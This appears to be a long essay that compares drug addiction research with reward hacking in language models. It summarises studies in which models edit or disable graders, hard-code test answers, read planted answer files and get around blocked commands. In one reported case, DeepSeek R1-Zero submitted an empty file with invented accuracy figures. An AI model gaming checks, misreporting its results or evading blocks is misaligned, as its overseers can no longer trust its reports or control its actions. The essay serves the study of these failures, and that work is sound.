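| Cocaine | 16.2% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 91.5% | 15.4% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Other stimulants | 15.3% | 11.2% | – | – |
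| Cannabis | 46.3% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Psychedelics | 10.6% | 4.9% | – | – |

The 32 and 67.5 percent figures for tobacco dependence differ partly because the first covers only the years before the interview, and many smokers were still young when interviewed. The 32 percent figure also counts anyone who had ever smoked a cigarette as a user. The period matters less for cocaine, because about seven tenths of the people who ever become dependent on it do so within ten years, compared with less than a quarter for nicotine.

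The heroin figure is uncertain, both because its standard error of 5.6 percentage points implies a range of roughly 12 to 34 percent and because surveys miss people who have died. The sample included 64 heroin users among 2,242 people aged 35 to 44, but only 13 among 1,462 people aged 45 to 54. Only one of those 13 had ever been dependent. Anthony and colleagues suspected that early deaths among dependent users explained part of the drop, though the older group may also have had less access to heroin when young.

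### Rats with the same access to cocaine

People who become dependent often had more of the drug, or an easier supply, than those who did not, but an experimenter can give every rat the same access. In *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat*, Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004) trained rats to inject themselves with cocaine by poking their noses into a hole. The rats had access for about three months, during which the researchers repeatedly tested them in three ways. They counted how often a rat kept poking while a signal showed that no cocaine was available, and measured how much cocaine it took when an electric shock came with the drug. They also raised the number of pokes needed for each dose until the rat gave up. *Animal models of compulsive cocaine use* (Oxford University Press) describes the method.

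Only 17 percent of the rats scored high on all three tests, according to the French newsletter RT Flash. A later review, *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, reports this behaviour in about 20 percent of rats after 100 days of cocaine, but not after 40 days. Deroche-Gamonet's team also gave the rats a small dose after five days without cocaine and measured how hard they tried to get more. The rats that tried hardest had become more persistent on all three tests over the preceding months, while those that tried least had not.

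The size of this minority depends heavily on how researchers score the tests. In a repeat with 43 rats, *Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*, a rat passed a test if it scored above the group's 60th percentile, so about 40 percent passed each one. If the tests were unrelated, about 6 percent would pass all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and if they ranked the rats identically, 40 percent would. Eight rats (19 percent) passed all three, so the tests overlap but don't measure exactly the same thing. In another repeat, *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior*, 5 of 45 rats did. RT Flash compares the 17 percent of rats with 15 percent of human users, but the match means little because a different cut-off would have changed the rats' figure.

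The eight rats that passed all three tests had taken no more cocaine in total than the rats that passed none, so something other than the amount of drug must have made them behave differently. Part of the cause was probably present before they first took cocaine. In two studies by David Belin and colleagues, impulsive rats and rats that preferred new surroundings were more likely to become compulsive users. Rats that ran about more when placed somewhere new were quicker to start taking stimulants, but less likely to become compulsive.

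de Guglielmo, Carrette and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors*, tested more than 500 rats from a genetically diverse stock. After ten daily sessions of two hours, the rats had 14 of six hours. About 80 percent increased their intake and 20 percent kept it low, so here the resistant animals were the minority. Rising intake, effort for a dose and persistence despite shocks tended to go together. Increasing one's intake is a weaker sign of compulsion than passing all three tests, so the two results are compatible, but neither gives a natural fraction of rats that are prone to addiction.

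Developers of language models could run an even better controlled version of this experiment. They can copy a model exactly and train one copy with a shortcut available and the other without it, whereas even littermate rats differ before their first dose.

### What heritability measures

Twin and adoption studies have repeatedly found a genetic influence on alcoholism. According to *Addiction and Choice* (Heyman, 2013), the smaller literature on heroin, cocaine and marijuana suggests the same. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half the genes that vary between people. Suppose the correlation on some measure of dependence is 0.60 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins. In the simplest model, the gap of 0.25 reflects half the genetic influence, so researchers double it to get a heritability of 0.50.

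Heritability is the share of the variation in a population that goes with genetic differences:

h² = V(genes) / [V(genes) + V(surroundings)]

Heritability is the genetic variance divided by the total variance, so if the genetic variance and the variance due to surroundings are both 4, heritability is 0.50. Suppose everyone moves to a place where heroin is equally cheap, and the variance due to surroundings falls to 1. Heritability rises to 0.80, although nobody's genes have changed and dependence may have become far more common. If heroin then disappears, nobody can become dependent on it, so there is no variation in dependence to divide between genes and surroundings. The genetic variance can change as well, because a gene that affects the response to heroin has no effect on dependence in people who never take it.

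A heritability of 0.50 therefore does not mean that half of any person's dependence is genetic, or that cutting the supply would have little effect. Heritability can also differ between populations. *Beyond Drug Reward* describes an experiment in which researchers bred rats for how strongly they avoided cocaine. The estimated heritability was 0.49 in one stock and 0.63 in another, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

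### Long follow-ups and national surveys

The longest studies of heroin users make dependence look close to permanent. *A 33-Year Follow-up of Narcotics Addicts* (Hser, Hoffman and colleagues, 2001) traced 581 men who entered a compulsory California programme for heroin-dependent offenders between 1962 and 1964. By 1996–97, 284 of them had died, most often from an overdose or other accidental poisoning. Of the 242 men the researchers interviewed, 56 percent tested negative for opiates, but they made up only 23 percent of the original group.

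Men who had been abstinent for up to five years at the 1985–86 interview were about as likely to be abstinent a decade later (17 percent) as men who had been using heroin (15 percent). Among men with six to 15 years of abstinence, 75 percent were abstinent a decade later, as were 72 percent of those with more than 15 years, though these two groups had only about 35 men each. The men with long abstinence may also have been those who found it easier to stay off heroin, rather than men whom the abstinence itself protected.

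The Australian results are more hopeful. Recovery Research Institute's *A 20-year study of heroin use disorder* summarises a study of 615 people dependent on heroin in Sydney, 535 of whom were entering treatment. Of the 401 people interviewed 18 to 20 years later, 24 percent had used heroin in the past month and 14 percent were dependent on it. But 109 people had died and about 105 did not take part, so only about 56 percent of the original 615 were known to be alive and free of heroin dependence. Nearly half of those interviewed were still in treatment, and 83 percent used other substances, including alcohol.

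In general population surveys, most people who become dependent recover. Heyman analysed an American survey of more than 42,000 people and found that half of those who became dependent on cocaine were in remission within four years, compared with six years for marijuana and 16 for alcohol. *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?* reports a Canadian survey in which 72 percent of people who had ever been dependent on cannabis were in remission. *Are common mental disorders more persistent over time?* cites an American study in which 31 percent of people with a drug use disorder met the criteria again during the next three years.

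The contrast is partly due to differences between drugs, since the long follow-ups cover heroin and these surveys mainly cover other drugs. But the Vietnam veterans had all used the same drug, and those who entered treatment still relapsed far more often than the formerly addicted men as a whole.

### How clinics collect the longest cases

Suppose 100 people become dependent every year. Of each 100, 80 recover after two years and never relapse, and the other 20 remain dependent for 20 years. Five years after becoming dependent, only 20 percent of each year's group are still dependent.

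A researcher who surveyed everyone dependent today would find 160 short cases (80 new cases a year, each lasting two years) and 400 long ones (20 a year, each lasting 20 years). Long cases were 20 percent of the people who became dependent, but they are 71 percent of those dependent at any one time.

Sampling from a clinic skews the results a second time, because people with longer histories have more reason to ask for help. Suppose 5 percent of the short cases and 20 percent of the long cases seek treatment this year. The clinic then sees eight short cases and 80 long ones. If the researcher follows them for five years, all the short cases recover, as do the 20 long cases that were already in their last five years of dependence. The other 60 of the 88 patients, or 68 percent, are still dependent. A careful study of the clinic would therefore report 68 percent, compared with 20 percent for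 all new cases, even if treatment did no harm.

In Heyman's survey, only 16 percent of people who currently met the criteria for dependence were in treatment, so a sample of patients leaves out most dependent people. Sampling admissions makes the distortion worse, because someone who relapses and returns to the clinic five times has five chances of being selected. Like a sample of patients, a collection of an AI agent's worst transcripts can show what the problem looks like, in this case cheating, but not how often it happens.

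Surveys have the opposite problem, because they miss people who have died and probably miss some who are in prison or hard to find. If the California researchers had reported only on the men they interviewed, the share with a negative test would have been 56 percent instead of 23. Heyman argues that too few people are missing from the national surveys to change the overall picture. His argument is more plausible for cannabis than for heroin.

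### Brain disease or choice

Many researchers describe addiction as a chronic, relapsing brain disease in which repeated drug use changes the brain and makes further use compulsive. Some of the best evidence comes from work that Serge Ahmed and George Koob began in the 1990s. Rats with six hours of access to cocaine a day steadily increased their intake, while rats with one hour did not. The long-access rats also needed a stronger current before they would work for electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system, which suggests that rewards in general had become weaker for them. In a later experiment by other researchers, the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, declined as rats took more cocaine. Giving them L-DOPA, from which the brain makes dopamine, reversed the increase in intake, which is evidence that the decline in dopamine helped cause it.

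Brain differences between compulsive and other users are harder to interpret. *Cocaine addicted rats show reduced neural activity as revealed by manganese-enhanced MRI* compares rats that had been taking similar amounts of cocaine. The compulsive rats had reduced neural activity, but this could have been caused by the drug or been present before the first dose.

Heyman accepts that drugs change the brain but denies that this makes their use compulsive. Most people dependent on illegal drugs stop by about age 30, usually without professional help. They stop for reasons that also influence ordinary decisions, such as money, fear of the law and the respect of their families. He also cites the experiments in which most rats preferred sweetened water to cocaine, though *A choice-based screening method for compulsive drug users in rats* reports a similar test in which about 15 percent kept choosing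 the drug. Heyman argues that genetic influence on addiction does not make it compulsive either, because identical twins are also more alike than fraternal twins in their religious and political beliefs, which nobody calls compulsive.

Heyman uses *melioration*, the tendency to choose whatever is worth more at the moment, to explain why people persist in something that harms them. In an invented example, an ordinary day is worth 10 points to someone who has not used a drug recently, and a day with the drug is worth 12. Each day of use in the past ten days takes one point off today, whether or not the person uses the drug again. Someone who never uses the drug gets 10 points a day. Someone who uses it every day gets only 2, but would get 0 today by abstaining. Using the drug is always worth more that day, even though daily use leaves the person worse off over a year, so no loss of control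 is needed to explain the habit. A new job or a threat of divorce can make abstaining the better choice by changing what a day without the drug is worth.

This account explains why so many people stop, but the reasons they give may not be the causes. People with jobs and families may have had milder dependence to begin with. Heyman claimed in 2013 that nobody had shown a causal link between drug-induced brain changes and compulsive use. The L-DOPA result a year later means that claim needs qualifying, although the result concerned rising intake, not use despite punishment.

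Heyman's own figures suggest that some people recover much more slowly than others. He argues that the chance of stopping stays constant from year to year, so longer use does not make it harder to stop. With a half-life of four years, about 1 percent of people would still be dependent on cocaine 25 years after their dependence began. Dependence on illegal drugs typically starts at about age 20, and Heyman reports that about 5 percent are still dependent on cocaine well into their 40s. For marijuana, a half-life of six years would leave about 2 percent dependent after 35 years, but he reports 8 percent well into their 50s. The choice account fits the majority well, while the disease account better fits the minority who recover slowly. Even for them, long duration alone does not show that the drug damaged their brains.

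### Where the situation matters and where the person does

Situations seem to largely determine who is exposed to drugs. About 35 percent of American soldiers in Vietnam used heroin there, compared with 2.2 percent of the men in Anthony's survey of the general population. In the same survey, people in large cities had nearly twice the odds of drug dependence of people in rural areas, but no higher odds of dependence on alcohol or tobacco, which are on sale everywhere. It is less certain that lasting differences between people matter more than situations for who stays dependent.

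Disposition also matters for who tries drugs in the first place. *Transitions in Illicit Drug Use Status Over 3 Years* cites a national study in which adults were more likely to start using illegal drugs if they had suffered childhood abuse, had mood or personality disorders, or came from families with drug or alcohol problems. Among the soldiers in Vietnam, misconduct before service strongly predicted heroin use.

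The situation also affects the share of users who become dependent. In Vietnam, 54 percent of heroin users became addicted, compared with 22 percent of male users in Anthony's survey. Some of that gap reflects people at home who tried heroin only once or twice. But 73 percent of soldiers who used it at least five times became addicted, while an earlier American survey found dependence or abuse in 44 percent of people who had used it more than five times. The definitions differ, so the exact gap is uncertain. The situation seems to have affected the number of users much more than the share who became dependent.

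*Environment-dependent behavioral traits and experiential factors shape addiction vulnerability* (Fouyssac, Puaud and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same surroundings can make rats less likely to start taking a drug but more likely to become compulsive users. Rats in enriched housing were less likely than rats in standard housing to start taking cocaine. But in a second group of 48 rats, half in each kind of housing, every rat that met all three criteria for compulsive use after about 50 days came from the enriched housing. The researchers suggest that these rats took cocaine to relieve the distress of moving from a stimulating home to a bare test chamber, whereas the Rat Park rats had the drug at home. The result needs repeating with more animals, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that surroundings affect only whether an animal is exposed to the drug.

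Recovery from dependence also depends on the situation, as the soldiers' recovery at home showed. Lasting differences between people matter too. In the Australian study, people who had major depression at the start did consistently worse over the next two decades. But the veterans' backgrounds did not predict well who was addicted after the war, so the evidence does not show that disposition matters more than circumstances in keeping people dependent. It supports the narrower conclusion that both affect every transition, that surroundings most clearly affect who starts, and that individual differences are easiest to see when everyone has had the same access to the drug.

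## How reinforcement learning turns a discovered shortcut into a tendency

Researchers usually study drug users after the habit has formed, so they have to work out which differences between people existed before it. The developers of a language model can watch a tendency form, because they decide what the model encounters in training and can measure how often it takes a shortcut before, during and after training.

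### A worked example

Policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, can learn only from attempts the model makes. If a coding agent never edits the grading script during training, there is no such tampering to reinforce.

Suppose an agent can either tamper with the grader, for a reward of 1.0, or work honestly, for an average reward of 0.6 (perhaps because 60 percent of honest attempts succeed). Let p be the chance that it tampers, and let the agent have a single parameter θ, the log-odds of p:

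θ = ln[p / (1 − p)]

After each attempt, the algorithm changes θ by the learning rate, here 0.1, times the reward, times the slope of the log-probability of the action taken. That slope is 1 − p for tampering and −p for honest work. Weighting the two possible changes by how often they happen gives the expected step:

0.1 × [p × 1.0 × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × 0.6 × p] = 0.1 × 0.4 × p(1 − p)

The step is 0.01 when p is 0.5, but only 0.00004 when p is 0.001. This table shows how many updates the agent needs, at the expected rate, before it tampers half the time.

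| Starting chance of tampering | Updates until p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 330 |
| 0.01 | about 2,700 |
| 0.001 | about 25,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 250,000 |
| 0 | never |

An agent that starts out tampering 0.1 percent of the time takes about 25,000 updates to reach 50 percent, and about nine tenths of those updates go to reaching 1 percent. Anything that raises the rate early, such as training on a few examples of tampering, therefore eliminates most of the updates needed. Going from 50 to 90 percent takes only another 330 updates.

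Two identical copies of an agent trained on the same tasks could also end up with different tendencies by chance. At p = 0.001, one tampering attempt raises θ by about 0.1, while 999 honest attempts lower it by about 0.06 in total. A copy that happens to tamper three times in its first thousand attempts will therefore have a higher θ than one that never does.

A penalty reverses the process. If the developers detect tampering and cut its reward to 0.2, the expected step is the same size but in the opposite direction. The chance of tampering then falls from 90 to 50 percent in about 330 updates, but takes another 25,000 to reach 0.1 percent. Training can quickly make a common shortcut uncommon, but it has little effect on one that is already rare.

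A language model uses the same billions of parameters for many tasks, so training on one task can change how likely the model is to take a shortcut on another, even a task it has never tried. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt earns the same reward, none is reinforced.

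### Training with and without examples of cheating

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, tested how much the starting point matters. They gave language models one Python file containing an arithmetic puzzle and another containing the code that checked the answer. The puzzle was to combine some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A model could pass the check by solving the puzzle, changing the numbers or target to make it easy, or rewriting the checking code to accept any answer. The training reward depended almost entirely on whether the check passed, but the researchers also recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

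Eight models were first trained with reinforcement learning alone. Six did not learn to cheat and got better at the puzzles instead, even though cheating would have earned the reward. One of the two that did learn to cheat, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually did so in about 60 percent of attempts.

The researchers then added a common preparatory step, fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. The examples were 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, selected only for passing the check. About 1.2 percent, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. But several that had previously resisted cheating started to cheat within about 100 training steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with hack rates above 96 percent.

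When the team removed the cheating examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again, its hack rate stayed near zero throughout, and it solved about 78 percent of the puzzles without cheating. This is strong evidence that exposure to the examples caused the difference, because the model, the puzzles and the reward were the same in both runs. The result also fits the worked example, where a small rise in a rare behaviour can be hard to detect at first and still decide the outcome.

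Larger doses of cheating examples generally had larger effects. Khalifa and colleagues gave three small models 2,000 examples each, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent showed cheating. Cheating spread most slowly in all three models at the 5 percent dose. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80 percent at every dose, so the dose affected only how fast it got there. The other two models levelled off at lower rates with the smallest dose, which the simple arithmetic does not predict.

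However, exposure alone was not enough to produce the tendency. Llama3.1-8B, which is about the same size as the models that cheated most, hardly ever cheated even after fine-tuning on the contaminated examples. The researchers suggest that its earlier training may explain this, but they did not test the idea. The models differed in how they responded to the same exposure, as did the rats that had equal access to cocaine.

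Examples may also affect how a model cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheating, almost always disabled the check. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating by itself, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Developers can also change what training rewards. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for cheating by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and larger reductions suppressed cheating more. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes an experiment in the same environment that used demonstrations, 10 percent of which showed cheating. A model rewarded only for passing the check soon learned to exploit it, but one also rewarded for resembling the demonstrations cheated very little. Most of the demonstrations were honest, so cheating usually made the model resemble them less.

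### When training never finds the honest solution

A model's attempts can lack an honest solution for the same reason they can lack a shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017, into text. In one game, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track but earns reward whenever it crosses an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can collect reward by stepping back and forth over one tile. A hidden score measures whether the agent does what the designers wanted.

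The researchers used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four did badly on both observed reward and hidden score. In Boat Race, the two largest learned to step back and forth, which brought their observed reward to about 22 and their hidden score to about 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. The models found the shortcut immediately, and training reinforced it before any of them had tried the better strategy.

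In another game, Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a tile that reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden score, which measures play by the designers' standard, from −62.5 to about 25. It also opened a gap between that score and the observed reward, which was about 40 after training.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried to get the models to explore more. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe route in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Neither showing the model more of its recent moves nor assigning credit to individual moves helped. A small bonus for varied output did not affect the shortcuts, and a large one made the output incoherent. The prompts never told the models what the designers wanted, so these experiments show that training can reinforce an unintended strategy, but not that the models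 disregarded an instruction.

### Two DeepSeek models on the same tasks

Evidence from larger models is less controlled. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two older DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly by fine-tuning on examples, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. Both worked as agents on tasks such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5).

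In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

Thaman reports that the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. That breakdown deserves less weight than the overall result, because the paper's sample sizes imply that V3 took only about two shortcuts in total, too few to produce the nonzero rates reported for it in all four families.

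The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek's methods differed in other ways after the initial training. Reinforcement learning does not always lead to a high hack rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained with it and took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. The type of training seems to matter a great deal, but what developers reward, penalise and show the model probably matters more than whether they use reinforcement learning.

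### Does training produce a habit or a plan?

A rising hack rate does not show what the model has learned. On one account, reward strengthens whatever produced it, in situations like the one where the agent received it. An agent that has received high scores for writing correct programs becomes more inclined to write correct programs. It may be able to predict that editing the grader would raise its score, but that won't incline it to do so unless training has also reinforced pursuing high scores. Similarly, a person can know that heroin is intensely pleasurable and have no wish to try it.

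Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, instead analyse an agent that chooses actions to maximise its future reward. In their terms, such an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase the reward it observes. They look for these goals with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows link the agent's actions to their effects on the world and on its reward. If a path runs from an action through the reward function to the reward, the agent may have an incentive to tamper with that function. It does not need to have tampered before, because it can work out the consequences in advance.

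Their main example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid:

reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want a, the reward for each diamond in the goal area, to be 1 and b, the reward for each rock, to be −1. At first the program wrongly rewards rocks, but the agent can correct this by visiting the user. The agent can also flip either value by standing on a particular square. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is −1, but setting both values to 1 raises the observed reward to 3. The agent therefore maximises observed reward by setting both values to 1 and collecting every diamond and rock.

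One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that a future change to the function cannot make a plan look better. This can backfire if the agent considers how a different function would change its own later actions. It then avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores that effect, it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Both results depend on further assumptions, such as that changing the reward function has no direct effect on anything else in the world.

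Everitt and colleagues note that their diagrams can rule out an incentive to tamper but cannot prove that one exists. Their analysis also concerns the objective designers give an agent, whereas the account based on habits concerns what a trained network learns. The two therefore do not strictly contradict each other, but they lead to different expectations about how an agent will behave in a new environment.

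| New environment | Expected from a habit | Expected from planning for reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can edit the grading script for the first time | Honest work, unless the situation resembles one where training rewarded cheating | Tampering, once the agent recognises that it would pay |
| A familiar shortcut no longer raises the score | The agent keeps taking it, at least at first | The agent stops once it learns of the change |
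| A different shortcut becomes available | Depends on how closely it resembles the old one | The agent takes it if it pays more than honest work |

Psychologists use a similar test with animals. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, describes rats that learn to press a lever for food and later associate that food with nausea. Rats that have had limited training then stop pressing, which suggests they had been planning to get the food. After long training, they keep pressing, as though from habit. An equivalent test for a coding agent would be to tell it that the grader ignores edits to the script, and count how often it edits the script anyway.

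Countdown-Code provides some evidence about the third row of the table. After training on the puzzles, Khalifa and colleagues gave three of their models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, with some of the tests visible. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models had mostly learned to disable the check in the puzzles, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into their programs. A narrow habit of editing one file cannot explain that, though a broader habit of doing whatever makes a check pass could, and so could planning.

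*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned gaming has also generalised to direct reward tampering, but only rarely, and that this has not yet been shown to happen under natural conditions.

Whether a trained agent aims for reward may depend on the algorithm. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter. The distinction between repeating reinforced actions and planning to get reward is also less clear in language models, because they have read about rewards, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. A model might first tamper because it has worked out that tampering would increase its reward,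 and training would then reinforce both the action and the reasoning behind it. Redish similarly points out that someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is planning, even if the drug use itself is habitual.

### A prediction error that never settles

Ordinary learning from reward slows down as the reward becomes predictable. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004), Redish proposed that addictive drugs prevent this. In the brain, dopamine seems to signal the prediction error δ. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so Redish added a surge D that learning cannot cancel:

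δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

Here V(s) is the learned value of the state that led to the drug, and the other terms come from ordinary temporal-difference learning. With an ordinary reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, V(s) rises to 1, the error falls to zero and learning stops. In one of Redish's simulations, the drug had a reward of 1 and a surge of 0.025. Once V(s) reaches 1, the error stays at 0.025 however often the animal takes the drug. With a learning rate of 0.1, each dose adds 0.0025 to the value, so 400 more doses double it.

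The simulated agent chose the drug more often the more it had already taken, but a large enough alternative reward could still make it switch. This switching fits the behaviour of the rats that gave up cocaine for sweetened water and the veterans who gave up heroin after returning home. Redish thought it highly unlikely that the drug's value would really grow forever, and he found similar behaviour when he made dopamine less effective with each dose.

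Later experiments gave the model mixed support. In one, rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The researchers then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model predicts that the remaining lever will still gain value, because every dose produces a positive error, but the rats' behavior did not match this prediction.

Another test used *blocking*. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone added later, because the food is no longer a surprise. In Redish's model, a drug always produces a prediction error, so the animal should learn about the tone anyway. In the first such test with a drug, rats did not learn about the added cue. In a later experiment with nicotine, most rats showed normal blocking, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine showed it only for food. Redish's model may therefore describe a vulnerable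 minority better than it describes drug users in general. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues more broadly that models based on prediction errors need to take more account of context.

Tampering with the score raises r, the ordinary reward, whereas the drug in Redish's model adds to the prediction error itself. If tampering always earns 1.0, a learner that predicts its rewards comes to expect 1.0, and the error disappears. GRPO likewise has nothing left to reinforce when every attempt in a group tampers successfully. A reliable way to cheat is therefore more like an unusually large natural reward than like cocaine, unless the agent can keep raising its score without limit.

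Tolerance and withdrawal have no clear equivalent in this kind of training either. A score of 1.0 has the same numerical value on an agent's thousandth attempt as on its first, and the agent suffers nothing when the scores stop. Redish's 2004 model of addiction left out both tolerance and withdrawal, but other models make them central.

Unlike a drug user's habit, a model's learned tendency stops changing once developers stop updating its parameters. The model may repeat a shortcut within a session because the earlier attempt is still in its context. But the tendency would strengthen or weaken only with further training, which could include training on records of its sessions.

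## What raises and lowers reward hacking from one task to another

The same model can reward hack much more often on some tasks than on others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of a test called MirrorCode, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). In Anthropic's own tests, summarised on the web page *Reward Hacking*, it cheated on 45 percent of impossible coding problems and 24 percent of impossible tasks on a graphical interface. The model's parameters were the same in every test, so the differences must come from the tasks, how testers ran them and defined cheating, or chance. Experimenters can find out which features of a task matter by changing them one at a time.

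### How easily the agent finds the shortcut

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a collection of text games with planted shortcuts. The agent plays a game such as Wordle, guessing a secret five-letter word, and can also browse a simulated file system. Some of the files contain the answer, or a copy of the game's code with a bug the agent can exploit. In Wordle, the bug fills out a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's private instructions or write text that the opponent will see. The software records a hack when the agent opens the planted file, writes to it or uses the bug, so nobody has to judge the transcripts.

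This makes detection reliable but does not establish intent. The Wordle prompt told the agent that it had access to the user's files and did not forbid opening them. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might open an answer file out of curiosity.

To test how much the ease of finding the answer affects hacking, they made six versions of Wordle and ran each model 30 times on each. In the easiest version, the prompt gave the location of the answer file. In the next, the file was in the agent's starting folder among some decoys. In the others it was buried deeper, and in the hardest it was also encrypted, with the key in a separate folder. The hack rate fell as the file became harder to find. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file in every run of the easiest version and in no run of any other, although finding it in the second version only required listing the contents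 of a folder.

A tester would conclude that these two models always cheat or that they never do, depending on whether the test used only the easiest version or one of the others. The change in ease may not fully explain the drop, because a prompt that gives a file's location can look like permission to open it.

Testers can also restrict access to a shortcut the agent already knows about. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took two existing sets of coding problems and changed the unit tests, the short programs that check the code, so that they contradicted the written specification. An agent that follows the specification must fail these tests, so any pass means it took a shortcut. When the researchers hid the tests, agents almost never passed, but they also did worse on the original, solvable problems. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored their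 performance on those problems. It also stopped them from rewriting the tests, but not from writing code that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports an even larger contrast between two sets of tasks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 percent. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea to bypass it.

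However, the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different agent software, and METR searched them more thoroughly. It read every run in the three groups of RE-Bench tasks where it had found cheating among the high scores, whereas on HCAST it read only runs that another model had flagged. The more thorough search probably explains part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if METR had missed about 98 percent of the cheating on HCAST.

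Closing one shortcut may also lead an agent to look for another. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Rogero describes this and several similar cases as escalation. The cases come from different models and tests, so they show that agents sometimes switch to another shortcut, but not how often. Similarly, some veterans drank more after giving up heroin. Such switching could not be observed in the six versions of Wordle, because each contained only one planted shortcut.

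### How hard the honest work is

Roth and colleagues found that, for most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily as they made three games harder. They cut the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, increased the disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and scrambled a sliding puzzle with between 5 and 50 random moves. Five models played each version ten times. In one Wordle game with two guesses, the agent noted the limit, read the program's code and planned to use the bug. It then found the answer file and entered the word.

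With ten runs, a hack rate can have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so a difference between two neighbouring levels is weak evidence that difficulty affects hacking. The steady rise across several models and games is better evidence. Harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding puzzle also take more moves, which gives the agent more time to look around. But this can't explain the rise in Wordle, where the harder versions allowed fewer guesses.

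Rogero reports a similar effect in the benchmark that compared the two DeepSeek models. Some models that took no shortcuts on its standard tasks took them on harder versions.

Shortcuts can also be in the data an agent analyses. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents tables of data and asked them to write a program that predicts one column from the others. The agents tried to get the best score on a public test set. The researchers then scored the same program on hidden data without the shortcut.

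In one of the three tasks, the rows come in groups, like repeated readings from the same device:

target = part predictable from the 50 features + group offset + noise

These parts make up about 40, 40 and 20 percent of the variance. The public test rows belong to the same groups as the training rows, so a program can look up each group's offset and explain up to about 80 percent of the variance. On the hidden data, where every group is new, it can explain at most 40 percent. In another task, each test row has near-copies in the training data with the same target. The remaining task is to predict coin flips. No method can do better than chance on new data, but an agent can try many programs and keep one that happens to fit the public labels.

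Two language-model judges classified 57.1 percent of all runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 percent for the grouped data, 72.5 percent for the near-copies and 16.3 percent for the coin flips. A judge from a model family that was not among the agents classified 59.5 percent of all runs as reward hacking.

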